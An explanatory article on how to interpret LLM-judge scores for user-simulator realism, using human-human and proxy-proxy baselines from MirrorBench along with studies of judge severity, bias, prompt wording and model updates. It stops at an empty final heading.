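# Reading LLM judge scores against human-human and proxy-proxy baselines

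## What does an LLM judge's score measure, and what is a baseline for it?

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that a developer prompts to score or compare texts in place of a human rater. Developers turned to judges because chatbots write free text. A program can check a multiple-choice answer against a key, but no simple rule can grade a travel essay or a long conversation, and paying people to read thousands of them is slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the method and ran an early test of it in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. GPT-4, the strongest judge they tried, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. That result is about choosing the better of two answers, so it does not show what a score of 7 out of 10, or of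 0.55, means.

To get a score from an LLM judge, a developer writes a prompt that contains instructions and the text to grade, and the model returns a score, often with a sentence or two of reasoning. Some prompts don't define the numbers. A typical one in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) lists helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness as things to consider and specifies an integer score from 0 to 100, but doesn't describe what a 40 or an 80 looks like. Strictly, a judge's score measures how one model responds to one prompt and one text. Whether the response tracks a quality such as helpfulness or realism has to be established separately. *AI Measurement Science*, the Stanford textbook by Truong and Koyejo (2025), treats the judge as a measuring instrument for this reason, and warns that an instrument can be perfectly consistent and still worthless,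 like a bathroom scale that shows 70 kg whoever steps on it.

### User proxies and their realism

A user proxy, or user simulator, is a language model that plays the human user in a conversation with an assistant. Developers use proxies to test assistants. In τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service, one model plays the customer and the assistant has to change the booking or process the return. Developers also use proxies to generate conversations for training. *ToolMind Technical Report* (2025) describes a loop in which one model plays the user, another plays the assistant, and a third makes up the results of the assistant's tool calls. *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) adds a judge to the same kind of loop to score the conversations.

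Both uses go wrong if the proxy doesn't behave like people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with 451 people on 165 tasks and kept the assistant fixed. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulated customers tended to give all their details at once and seldom pushed back. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played the customer, 49.0% of its turns were polite and 1.0% were short. For people, the figures were 15.3% and 29.0%. Swapping one proxy for another also changes the result, by up to 9 percentage points in *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026).

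The choice of proxy also affects training. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant with different proxies and had 283 people compare the results. Training with a model that was only instructed to role-play a user brought no measurable gain, as people preferred the trained assistant to the original 51% of the time. When the proxy had learned from real users' messages, people preferred the trained assistant 58% of the time.

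An assistant can fail because its simulated user is realistic or because that user is confused, which is a good reason to score a proxy's human-likeness directly, apart from task success. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o as the assistant in coding and mathematics conversations. Its score fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when UserLM-8b, a model trained to write as users do, replaced a prompted GPT-4o as the user. They interpret the drop as a sign of realism. Zhou and colleagues tried UserLM-8b on customer service, where it sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer service agent. Assistants did worse with it than with real people, which Zhou's group attributes to its trouble following a complicated role. The tasks differ, so the two interpretations may both be right. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, built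 at SAP Labs, that scores human-likeness separately from task success.

### What the numbers on each scale stand for

MirrorBench starts from a real conversation, the human reference. It gives the proxy a short description of what the user wanted and how they behaved, has the proxy write its own version of the user's turns, and asks a judge to evaluate the result. The judge uses three formats, which correspond to those Zheng and colleagues proposed for grading assistants: judging one text alone, rating a text against a reference, and choosing between two texts.

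For the rubric verdict (RNR, for "Rubric-and-Reason"), the judge reads only the proxy's conversation and answers yes or no on whether the user seems real. The rubric's criteria are concise language, a real user's tone, and nothing scripted or artificial. MirrorBench runs the judge twice, counts yes as 1 and no as 0, and averages the two scores.

For the similarity score (GTEval), the judge reads the proxy's conversation and the human reference, each labeled as such, and returns a number from 0 to 1 for how closely the proxy's turns resemble the person's in style and realism. The prompt describes the bottom, middle and top of this scale. The judge is also instructed to return 0 when it cannot make the comparison safely, so an occasional zero may be a refusal.

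For the pairwise win rate (PI, for "Pairwise Indistinguishability"), the judge reads both conversations without labels, in random order, and either picks the one whose user sounds more human or declares a tie. The score is 1 if the judge picks the proxy, 0.5 for a tie, and 0 if it picks the person. MirrorBench averages three such judgements.

| Score | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric verdict | Every verdict is "no" | Half the verdicts are "yes" | Every verdict is "yes" |
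| Similarity score | Completely unlike the real user | Somewhat similar, with noticeable differences | Highly similar in style and realism |
| Pairwise win rate | The judge always picks the person | The judge favours neither | The judge always picks the proxy |

A 0.55 is therefore a middling similarity score but a nearly ideal pairwise win rate, since a proxy that resembles people perfectly should win about half the time. A win rate of 0.9 would mean that the judge rated the proxy as more human than the real person in 90% of comparisons, which may reveal more about the judge's criteria for sounding human than about the proxy. As a rubric verdict averaged over a dataset, 0.55 means that 55% of the conversations passed, not that each one sounds 55% human.

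### A thermometer with two marks

The prompt describes what each score should mean, but a particular judge may never give a 1, even to a real person. Finding out requires having the judge score real people.

A baseline for an LLM judge is the score that the same judge gives, under the same prompt, to texts whose origin is already known. It serves the same purpose as the ice and boiling-water marks on a thermometer. Without any marks, a mercury height of 11 cm can't be read as a temperature. But if the mercury stands at 5 cm in melting ice and 25 cm in boiling water, we can mark those heights as 0 and 100 degrees and divide the distance between them evenly. A height of 11 cm then means 30 degrees.

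Suppose a judge gives a proxy 0.55 for how human it sounds. If the judge gives real people 0.60, the proxy comes close to them and the judge rarely gives high scores. If real people get 0.95, the same 0.55 leaves a wide gap. Telling whether a gap is large for this judge takes a second reference point, such as the score for stiff, formulaic text that nobody would mistake for a person's. If that text scores 0.20 and people score 0.60, the proxy has covered 0.35 of the 0.40 between them, or about 88%. If people score 0.95, it has covered 0.35 of 0.75, or about 47%. If the formulaic text scores 0.50 and people score 0.60, the proxy is only halfway between them.

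The comparison with a thermometer has limits. Ice melts at the same temperature whichever thermometer is used, but a judge's reference points are its own outputs, and a developer has to collect them again for each new judge, prompt and set of conversations. Two reference points also don't make the scale between them even, so a step from 0.3 to 0.4 may not represent as much realism as a step from 0.8 to 0.9.

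The evaluator also has to choose the human text that sets the upper mark. This is easy for a rubric verdict, because the judge can read the real conversation alone. Hathidara and colleagues offer this as an option and treat the result as a practical upper bound. A format that compares two texts needs a second text alongside the human conversation, either another person's conversation or the same one again. MirrorBench compares the human conversation with itself for its human-human control, and a proxy's conversation with itself for its proxy-proxy control.

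The τ-bench study shows how much a human baseline can change the interpretation of a score, although its index draws mainly on word patterns, task outcomes and survey answers, and no judge rates how human a user sounds. Zhou and colleagues had three separate groups of people do the same tasks and measured how well the groups matched one another. On an index from 0 to 100, people reached 92.7. The best of 31 simulators, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0, which is 24 points below the maximum but 16.7 below people. It scored about the same for how it shares information (86.6) and how it reacts to errors (87.6), but people scored 97.9 and 93.5, so its shortfall is 11.3 points on the first and 5.9 on the second.

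### Three meanings of "calibration"

Hathidara and colleagues call their controls "calibration", a word that researchers also use for two other operations.

In MirrorBench, calibration means placing a score between reference points. Zheng and colleagues used the word in a similar sense in 2023, when they gave judges two identical answers "as a calibration" and the judges always returned a tie. This kind of calibration needs texts of known origin, but people don't have to rate them.

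Calibration can also mean correcting a judge with human labels. People score a sample of the texts, and the developer measures how far the judge's scores differ from theirs and adjusts for the difference. Truong and Koyejo recommend checking a judge against human annotations before relying on it, and *DIAL* (2026) combines several judges with a limited number of human comparisons to estimate what people prefer. Comparing scores with reference points doesn't always require this correction. If a judge scores every text 0.3 too low, its raw scores need correcting, but its scores for people and for formulaic text are also 0.3 too low, so a proxy's position between those two reference points stays the same.

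In much of machine learning, calibration means something else again: that stated confidence matches accuracy. If a judge attaches 80% confidence to a batch of verdicts, about 80% of them should be right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts cases into bins and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across them. Zhou and colleagues, following Seshadri and colleagues, adapt it to user proxies by sorting tasks by difficulty and comparing how often the assistant succeeds with simulated and with real users:

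ECE = Σ_b (|S_b| / N) × |p_sim(b) − p_human(b)|

Here S_b is the set of tasks in bin b, N is the total number of tasks, and the two p's are the success rates with the simulator and with people. So a "calibration error" in a paper on user simulation may be about task outcomes and unrelated to a judge's scores.

### Position bias and self-preference

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a text because of where it appears in the prompt. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models.

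The strength of position bias depends on the judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the answer shown first on 21 of 29 questions, while GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which chance could explain. Position bias also affects rubric-based scoring, not only choices between two texts. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that a cosmetic reordering changed the top-ranked answer on 15 to 41% of prompts.

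Self-preference is harder to establish and needs its own baseline, because a judge may rate its own work highly when that work is better. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had ten models choose sets of ready-made story elements, then rate their own and one another's sets from 1 to 7. Kimi K2.6 gave its own sets 4.88 on average and the others' 3.79, but nearly every other judge also placed Kimi's sets among the best. The average advantage for a judge's own sets was 0.003 points after the analysis adjusted for the quality of the sets and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges whose scores barely varied.

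*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a different result for written medical answers, where every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Both findings can be true if judges prefer their own way of writing, which the ready-made story elements removed. Human-likeness depends largely on how a text is written, so the medical result is probably the better guide to how judges score it. The judge in MirrorBench's main comparison, Claude-4-Sonnet, is also one of the six proxies under test.

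## Why can a judge's score not be read on its own?

Hathidara and colleagues changed only the judge in MirrorBench. GPT-4o played both the user and the assistant on ChatbotArena, a public set of real chats between people and language models. The similarity score ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81 depending on the judge, and GPT-4o gave the highest. The rubric verdict was about 0.96 to 0.98 with GPT-4o or GPT-5 as judge and about 0.79 to 0.82 with the others. The pairwise result, reported as a distance from 0.5, changed sign. GPT-4o and GPT-5 clearly favoured the proxy over the real person, while Claude-4-Sonnet and Gemini-2.5-Pro either showed no clear preference or favoured the person.

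A developer could therefore have announced that this proxy sounds more human than people do if the judge was GPT-5, but not if it was Claude-4-Sonnet. GPT-4o's high scores might come from a preference for its own writing or from leniency towards everyone. The test had only one proxy, so it can't separate these explanations. GPT-4o's scores for real people would help, because a lenient judge would rate them highly too.

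The level of a judge's score also depends on the conversations. In another MirrorBench experiment, with Claude-4-Sonnet as the judge, the GPT-4o proxy's similarity score was 0.554 on ChatbotArena and 0.228 on ClariQ, a set of conversations in which people clarify what they are searching for. Its pairwise win rate fell much less, from 0.499 to 0.419. If the proxy had sounded far less human on ClariQ, the judge should have picked the real person far more often. Part of the drop in similarity may come from length, since ClariQ conversations average 7 turns and ChatbotArena conversations 2.5, and a longer conversation gives a proxy more chances to differ from the particular person it is imitating.

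### Strict and lenient judges

Two teachers can agree on which essays are better and still give very different marks. Researchers in educational testing call this a difference in severity. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured severity for 12 LLM judges on 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, the Brazilian school-leaving exam, which are marked from 0 to 1000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points higher than human markers did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. The human marks came from online essay-correction services and may be imprecise, but the 219-point gap between the two judges doesn't depend on them.

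The judges also differed from each other far more than trained people do. On four sets of English essays, each scored by two trained raters, the raters' averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the eleven judges' averages spread over 15 to 33% of it. Eleven judges are more likely than two people to include an extreme case, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, which allow for the difference in group size. The judges' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times the raters'.

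Developers often choose a judge by its correlation with human scores, but correlation doesn't measure how severe the judge is, because adding the same number to all of its scores leaves the correlation unchanged. All 12 judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human marks on the Portuguese essays.

Subtracting a fixed number of points from each judge's scores would not fully solve the problem. On two of the four English sets, the judges were harsher towards strong essays than weak ones. A third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse.

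### Rating scales, wording and rubrics

The prompt affects the level of the scores even when the judge stays the same. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues had six judges score 5,497 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, then rescaled every score to 0–1. If the choice of scale made no difference, an item with 4 out of 5 would also get 80 out of 100. That was roughly true for tasks with fairly definite answers, such as rating how similar two sentences are in meaning. On open-ended tasks, such as rating a summary or a chatbot's answer, the scores matched much less closely across scales, especially for weaker judges.

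Li and colleagues also had 12 people rate 150 of the items on all three scales. The judges' scores were closest to the human ratings on the 0–5 scale and furthest on the 0–10 scale. The judges ran at a temperature of 1, which makes a model's output vary from run to run, so chance may account for some of the mismatch between scales.

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested how prompt wording affects judge scores. They took existing judge prompts and had a language model write four paraphrases of each. For example, "Is the response understandable?" became "Is the response in the above conversation clear and easy to comprehend?" Five models then judged material from 12 datasets under each wording. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all scores match and 0 when they match as often as expected by chance.

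When an LLM judge received the same prompt five times, its scores agreed at 0.89. When the prompt was worded five different ways, agreement averaged 0.40 in the table of results by task and model, although the paper's text gives 0.24. Ten people who worked from the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. Judges were more consistent on whether an answer was correct or supported by evidence than on whether a conversation was interesting or of high quality. Judgements of how human someone sounds are probably closer to those about interest and quality.

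Fleiss' kappa counts a 7 and an 8 as a full disagreement, which makes judges look less stable on a 10-point scale than they are. It also doesn't show whether the average score moved. The 0.89 depends on a temperature close to zero. At a temperature of 0.7, five runs of one unchanged prompt agreed at only 0.39, about as poorly as five different wordings did.

Sunkavalli's essay study compared how judges ranked from most lenient to most strict before and after a rewording of the rubric. For the Portuguese rubric, the order stayed nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for an identical order and 0 for no relation). For the English rubric, the correlation was only 0.56. A judge that is strict under one wording may therefore be fairly lenient under another, so a developer can't measure a judge's severity once and reuse the number with a new prompt.

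A judge's verdict can also stay the same when the meaning of the rubric changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criteria for 1,000 medical conversations and left the answers unchanged. A judge that follows the rubric should reverse its verdict each time, but Gemma did so in only 16.8% of cases and LLaMA in 32.2%. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked them by hand, so faulty reversals probably explain only some of the failures. In the other cases, the judge seems to have based its verdict on a general impression of the answer.

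Even when a judge follows its rubric closely, its scores depend on how strict the rubric's writers made it, so the same answer could get a different mark under another rubric. *LegalScope* (2026), a test of legal reasoning, went through three rubrics. The first produced a ceiling effect, with scores bunched at the top. The second was stricter but penalised ordinary omissions too heavily. The final one removed some of those penalties while keeping a high standard for the top mark of 4.

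### Updates to the judge model

Many developers use a judge hosted by a company that may replace or withdraw the model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average score changed in every pair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 133 points stricter than Sonnet 4.5, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was 125 points more lenient than Nova Lite. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two exams would see its students' average mark fall by 133 points even if their writing had not changed.

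Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found that an update can change the spread of a judge's scores as well as their overall level. They had older and newer versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals under identical prompts. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments still discussed the details of each one.

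Newer judges are therefore only sometimes stricter. In the same study, GPT-5.5 scored the proposals 0.73 standard deviations lower than GPT-5.4 did. *ROSE* (2026), a method for scoring programs that turn questions into database queries, handles judge updates by labeling every score with the judge model's name and release month. Readers can use the label to avoid comparing scores from different judges, but not to convert one judge's scores into another's.

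### Agreement on order without agreement on level

Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, compared scores from people with scores from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 242 customer-service conversations handled by AI voice agents. They used ten measures, such as how accurately the agent recorded order numbers. They concluded that people and LLM judges tend to agree on which measures come out high or low but disagree on the actual scores.

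The evidence for agreement on order is mixed. In the retail conversations, the human and judge scores correlated at 0.91 for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for GPT-5 across the ten measures. One measure is a count of turns, with values around 2, while the others lie between 0 and 1, so it raises the correlation greatly. The rank correlations, which limit its influence, were 0.62 and 0.54. In the telecom conversations they were only 0.24 and 0.50. These correlations also concern the order of the measures, so they don't show whether a judge and a person would agree on which conversation or agent was better.

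The judges and the human raters disagree much more clearly on level. One measure is the share of irreversible actions, such as cancelling a plan, that the agent carried out only after the customer confirmed. For telecom, the main human rater's average was 0.99, and the judges' averages were 0.20 and 0.19. Two other people who scored the same conversations gave between 0.79 and 0.90, so one unusual rater doesn't explain the gap. A manager who relied on the judges would think the agent usually acted without permission.

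Singh and colleagues cite a similar result from *Evaluating Large Language Models as Raters in Large-Scale Writing Assessments* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a psychometric study that compared people, GPT and Claude as essay raters. Both the people and the models ranked essays more reliably than they marked them against a fixed standard. Some of this difference follows from the definitions. A rater who marks every essay 10 points too low still ranks them correctly, so rankings can't be less reliable than marks.

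A judge can also agree with a person on which of two things is better and greatly exaggerate the difference. Asjad (2026), in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, studied decompilers, which turn a finished program back into source code that people can read. The result is hard to follow because the original names are gone, and a language model can refine it by supplying new names and comments. A human rater and an LLM judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, each scored the usefulness of 20 pairs of raw and refined code from 1 to 5. Both preferred the refined version in at least 18 of the 20 pairs, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.77. But the judge saw a gap 2.8 times as large:

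| Average usefulness (1–5) | Raw code | Refined code | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater | 3.00 | 4.25 | 1.25 |
| LLM judge | 1.30 | 4.75 | 3.45 |

The judge and the person disagree mostly about the raw code, which the judge rated nearly useless and the person rated moderately useful. If the person is right, the judge's scores make refinement look far more valuable than it is.

The sample is small, and the rater was a single volunteer with no experience in this kind of work. When four pairs came up a second time, the volunteer repeated the earlier score only a quarter of the time. The correlation of 0.77 covers raw and refined code together, and the difference between those is obvious, so it doesn't show that the judge could rank two refined versions as the volunteer would.

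### When rankings survive a change of judge

One reply is that score levels don't matter much, because developers mainly want to know which of two systems is better. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) makes this case with 480 chatbot answers scored by GPT-4.1-nano, using GPT-5's scores as the reference. GPT-4.1-nano scored 61% of the answers at exactly 0.85, and its scores correlated with GPT-5's at only 0.39. Yet when it gave two answers different scores, GPT-5 scored the same answer higher 73.6% of the time.

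The result was less encouraging for answers from more similar systems. Sood also compared 49 pairs of answers to the same question. GPT-4.1-nano gave equal scores in 23 pairs and agreed with GPT-5 on the better answer in 22 of the other 26. But 18 of those 22 pairs included an answer from a deliberately unhelpful system. In the remaining eight pairs, which came from more similar systems, the two models agreed four times, as often as expected by chance.

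Zhang and Yang describe a judge with a formula that helps explain when rankings survive:

s = g(w · z + b)

Here z is a list of the judge's assessments of a text's separate qualities, w is the weight it gives to each, b is its overall leniency, and g converts the total into a score without changing the order. Two judges that differ only in b rank all texts the same way, but judges that differ in w can rank some pairs in opposite orders. For example, if one simulated user is brief but stiff and another is wordy but natural, a judge that gives the most weight to brevity will score the first higher, and a judge that gives the most weight to tone will score the second higher. Adjusting b cannot make their rankings agree. If g is nearly flat, as it seems to be for Mistral Small 3.2, most texts tie and the scores provide hardly any ranking.

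A difference in g between judges can also change which of two systems scores higher on average, even if the judges rank the individual texts in the same order. Suppose one judge gives proxy A's two conversations 0.5 each and proxy B's 0.2 and 0.7. Proxy A is ahead on average, 0.50 to 0.45. A second judge ranks the four conversations in the same order but gives proxy A's 0.55 each and proxy B's 0.4 and 0.9, which puts proxy B ahead, 0.65 to 0.55.

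Real updates to a judge change its rankings. When Zhang and Yang used each judge to select the best 30% of the proposals, the update replaced 37% of the selection for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral. Some of that is chance, since a judge's selection also changes when the same version scores the proposals again. The updates replaced 12, 35 and 14 percentage points more of the selection, respectively, than these repeat runs did. Subasic and colleagues also report that rewording a prompt sometimes reverses the ranking of two models.

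Judges' choices between clearly different answers change less when the prompt changes. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, gave judges 1,753 questions with four answers each, one of them correct. Adding a sentence about what to look for raised the share of correct picks from 71.7% to 74.7%, and showing the judge an answer with a score already attached raised it by one or two percentage points. These are net changes, so a larger share of individual picks may have changed.

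With Claude-4-Sonnet as the judge, MirrorBench's ranking of the proxies barely changed when Hathidara and colleagues swapped the assistant. When they repeated the benchmark with different random seeds, the order held in 11 of 12 cases, and the exception was a near-tie, with a difference of 0.004. But neither test changed the judge. The judge-swap experiment did, with only one proxy, so it can't show whether a different judge would change the ranking.

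In the pairwise comparison, the ranking of the proxy against the real person depends on the judge. Rankings can also depend on the evaluation format. With Claude-4-Sonnet as the judge on ChatbotArena, the GPT-4o proxy scored higher than the Claude-4-Sonnet proxy on similarity (0.554 to 0.446) but lower on pairwise win rate (0.499 to 0.652).

Rankings are therefore most trustworthy when the systems differ widely in quality and the judges score for the same qualities. Often neither condition holds when developers are choosing between two leading models.

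### Questions that need a level

A ranking can't show whether the best system is good enough, and Sood accepts that safety thresholds and cost-benefit calculations need more than win rates. In Sunkavalli's essay study, with a pass mark of 600 out of 1000, Nova Lite would fail 56% of all the essays even though the human markers had passed them. Its correlation with the human marks was 0.47, the lowest of the 12 judges but not far below the highest, 0.56, so someone who looked only at correlations would have had little warning of this.

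A ranking also doesn't show how large a gap is. In the decompiler study, the human rater and the judge agreed that refinement helps, but whether it is worth using may depend on whether it adds 1.25 points or 3.45. A judge that is equally strict with every text leaves the gap unchanged. A judge that compresses all its scores into the top fifth of the scale shrinks the gap to a fifth of its size, and readers can't tell this from the two scores alone.

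For a user proxy, both questions are about real people. A developer who wants to replace human testers with a proxy needs to know how much the proxy differs from them, and even the best of six proxies could differ a lot.

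## How are the human-human and proxy-proxy controls built?

In MirrorBench's human-human control, the judge compares one person's conversation with itself. How much this control and the proxy-proxy control help in interpreting a proxy's score depends on how MirrorBench produces its conversations and turns the judge's answers into numbers.

### From a real conversation to a simulated one

Hathidara and colleagues took 795 English conversations with real users from four public datasets:

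| Dataset | Conversations | Average turns | What the users were doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatbotArena | 195 | 2.5 | Chatting with anonymous language models about anything from code to stories |
| ClariQ | 200 | 7.0 | Making vague search requests and explaining what they meant |
| OASST1 | 200 | 3.3 | Asking for advice, code or help with writing |
| QULAC | 200 | 2.0 | Clarifying a web search in a short exchange |

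MirrorBench sorts each dataset into groups, by number of turns or by topic, and samples each group roughly in proportion to its size, with a minimum for small groups. Unusual conversations may therefore count for a little more in the benchmark's averages than they would in the full datasets.

A language model then reads each real conversation and writes a description of the user, including their tone and persona, for the proxy to work from. The proxy never sees the original conversation, but the description helps it a lot by supplying details it would otherwise have to infer, such as that the user was terse and impatient. A MirrorBench score therefore measures how well a model acts out a person from a description, and the same model might sound less human if it were given only a task.

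A second model plays the assistant. It sees the real conversation and is told to reply much as the original assistant did. If the proxy departs from what the person wrote, the assistant answers from its own knowledge. This is meant to keep the simulated conversation on the same course as the real one, so that the judge compares ways of talking rather than topics. Hathidara and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that fewer than 1% had drifted.

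The simulated conversation also has exactly as many turns as the original, so MirrorBench doesn't test whether a proxy ends the conversation when a person would.

### How the judge's answers become scores

The judge evaluates each simulated conversation under three prompts, and all three tell it to ignore the assistant's messages. The similarity score is the average of the judge's ratings:

similarity = (1/c) × Σ_r J_r(proxy, human)

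J_r is the judge's rating on attempt r, and c is the number of attempts, here 1. The prompt lists three criteria: whether the proxy matches the person's formality, tone and verbosity; whether it sounds natural; and whether its messages suit the conversation.

For the pairwise win rate, MirrorBench calculates:

win rate = (1/c) × Σ_r ([v_r = p_r] + 0.5 × [v_r = tie])

Here v_r is the verdict on attempt r (A, B or tie) and p_r is the letter, A or B, under which the proxy appeared. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. MirrorBench makes c = 3 attempts and draws a new order for each.

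The formula for the rubric verdict is simpler:

rubric verdict = (1/c) × Σ_r y_r

where y_r is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and c is 2.

The prompts treat length differently. In the pairwise comparison, the judge is supposed to ignore how long the user's messages are, but verbosity counts towards the similarity score, and concise language is the first item in the rubric. A long-winded proxy should therefore lose marks on similarity and the rubric but not on the pairwise comparison, so a disagreement between these scores is not necessarily the judge's mistake.

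MirrorBench averages each score over the conversations in a dataset and adds a 95% confidence interval:

mean ± t × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the conversations' scores, n is their number, and t is a multiplier of about 2 for samples of this size. The interval covers the luck of which conversations ended up in the sample. It would be just as narrow if the judge scored every conversation 0.3 too low.

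### Where the similarity score comes from

MirrorBench calls the similarity score GTEval, a name that is older than the benchmark and has changed in meaning. "GT" stands for "ground truth", meaning the real conversation. Hathidara and colleagues credit the method to *DialogueForge* (2025), a study of how well language models simulate conversations between people and chatbots. That study in turn credits *BotChat* (2023).

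*BotChat* used a detection test called GTEval, which paired 222 human dialogues with model-generated counterparts cut to the same length. A judge read each pair, knowing that exactly one of the two dialogues contained text from a language model. *DialogueForge* also paired generated dialogues with real ones, but asked the judge whether either one seemed to involve AI-generated text.

In MirrorBench, the judge is told which conversation is the proxy's and rates how closely it resembles the other, so GTEval results from the two earlier papers can't be compared with MirrorBench similarity scores. MirrorBench's pairwise win rate is closer to the original test.

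### The same conversation twice

For each conversation, Hathidara and colleagues define the two controls as

HH = Judge(human, human)

PP = Judge(proxy, proxy)

and average each one over the dataset. They describe HH as an approximation of the highest score the judge gives to genuine human behaviour, and PP as an estimate of how the judge scores the proxy in isolation. The controls are optional, and their stated purpose is to expose judge biases, such as a taste for long or very polite messages, and to make the similarity and pairwise scores easier to interpret.

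For the similarity score, both controls should be close to 1, because each compares a text with a copy of itself. They can still score lower, because the prompt covers naturalness as well as resemblance, and a judge might mark down even a perfect copy if the user's messages seem unnatural. A refusal also counts as 0, and one refusal among ChatbotArena's 195 conversations would lower the average by about 0.005.

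If the controls use the published similarity prompt unchanged, one of its labels is false in each control. In HH, the prompt presents a copy of the person's conversation as a proxy's, and in PP it presents a copy of the proxy's conversation as real. A high score is probably still the obvious answer, because the two texts are identical.

For the pairwise win rate, both controls should be close to 0.5, because one copy takes the place of the proxy and the judge has no reason to prefer it to the other. If the judge declares a tie every time, the result is exactly 0.5. If it always picks the conversation it reads first, the result is still about 0.5, because the random order puts the counted copy first half the time. In this second case, with 195 conversations and three judgements each, chance would usually put the average between 0.46 and 0.54, so a control of 0.47 doesn't indicate a fault.

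Hathidara and colleagues describe PP as the proxy "in isolation," which is hard to reconcile with how PP is defined. The judge is always given two copies of the proxy's conversation and either rates how alike they are or picks the more human one. Neither result has to depend on how human the proxy sounds.

The judge can give a rubric verdict on a single text, including the human reference. A verdict on the human reference alone is a more informative baseline than HH because the judge has to assess whether a real person's text sounds real, and can't produce the expected result by detecting that two texts match.

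The verdict on the human reference is an upper bound only if the judge rates people at least as human as proxies. GPT-4o and GPT-5 picked a proxy over the real person in the pairwise comparison, and a judge that does this could also answer yes more often for the proxy than for people.

The two kinds of baseline are easy to confuse because they share a label. Hathidara and colleagues describe the strongest proxies as approaching the "HH ceiling" when they discuss the rubric verdict. The rubric prompt takes only one conversation, so HH there presumably means the human reference scored alone. PP has no useful counterpart for this score, because the rubric verdict already judges the proxy's conversation alone.

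In an appendix to the January 2026 version of the paper, Hathidara and colleagues describe using HH and PP to normalise judge scores in general. In the later version, they apply the formula that rescales a score between the two controls only to the pairwise win rate.

In the January version, Hathidara and colleagues also repeated MirrorBench's comparison of proxies with GPT-4o as the judge instead of Claude-4-Sonnet. The ranking stayed largely the same, but the scores were higher and the gaps between proxies smaller. The judge-swap experiment couldn't show whether the ranking would hold under a different judge because it used only one proxy.

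### One conversation, scored and controlled

Suppose a real person writes to a chatbot, "bike chain slipping since i put a new cassette on". The chatbot asks which gears are affected, and the person answers, "small ones mostly. chains old tho".

A model summarises this as a casual user who writes in short fragments and wants to know why their chain slips. The proxy works from that summary and opens with, "Hi! My bike chain has been slipping since I installed a new cassette. Could you help me work out why?" When the assistant asks about the gears, the proxy replies, "It mostly happens in the smaller gears. I should mention that the chain is quite old."

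For similarity, the judge might return 0.4 because the proxy has the right facts but is far more formal than the person. There is only one attempt, so this is the final score.

For the pairwise win rate, suppose the random order makes the proxy B, then A, then B over three attempts. On the first attempt, the judge picks A, the person, which counts as 0. On the second, it declares a tie, which counts as 0.5. On the third, it picks the person again, which counts as 0. The win rate is 0.5 divided by 3, or about 0.17.

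For the rubric verdict, the judge reads each conversation alone. It outputs "no" twice for the proxy's conversation, which gives 0, and "yes" twice for the person's, which gives 1.

In the human-human control, the judge sees the person's two messages next to an identical copy, and in the proxy-proxy control, it sees the proxy's two messages next to an identical copy. A careful judge rates both pairs 1 for similarity and calls both a tie.

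| What the judge reads | Similarity | Pairwise win rate | Rubric verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy's conversation and the person's | 0.4 | 0.17 | |
| Person's conversation twice (HH) | 1 | 0.5 | |
| Proxy's conversation twice (PP) | 1 | 0.5 | |
| Proxy's conversation alone | | | 0 |
| Person's conversation alone | | | 1 |

Suppose a different judge treats lower-case messages without apostrophes as a sign of a machine imitating a casual user. It would score the person's conversation 0 instead of 1 in the bottom row. The HH row could easily stay at 1 and 0.5, because the two copies are still identical. Replacing the stiff proxy with a convincing one would raise the scores in the first and fourth rows, but the PP row could stay the same.

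### Switching the controls on

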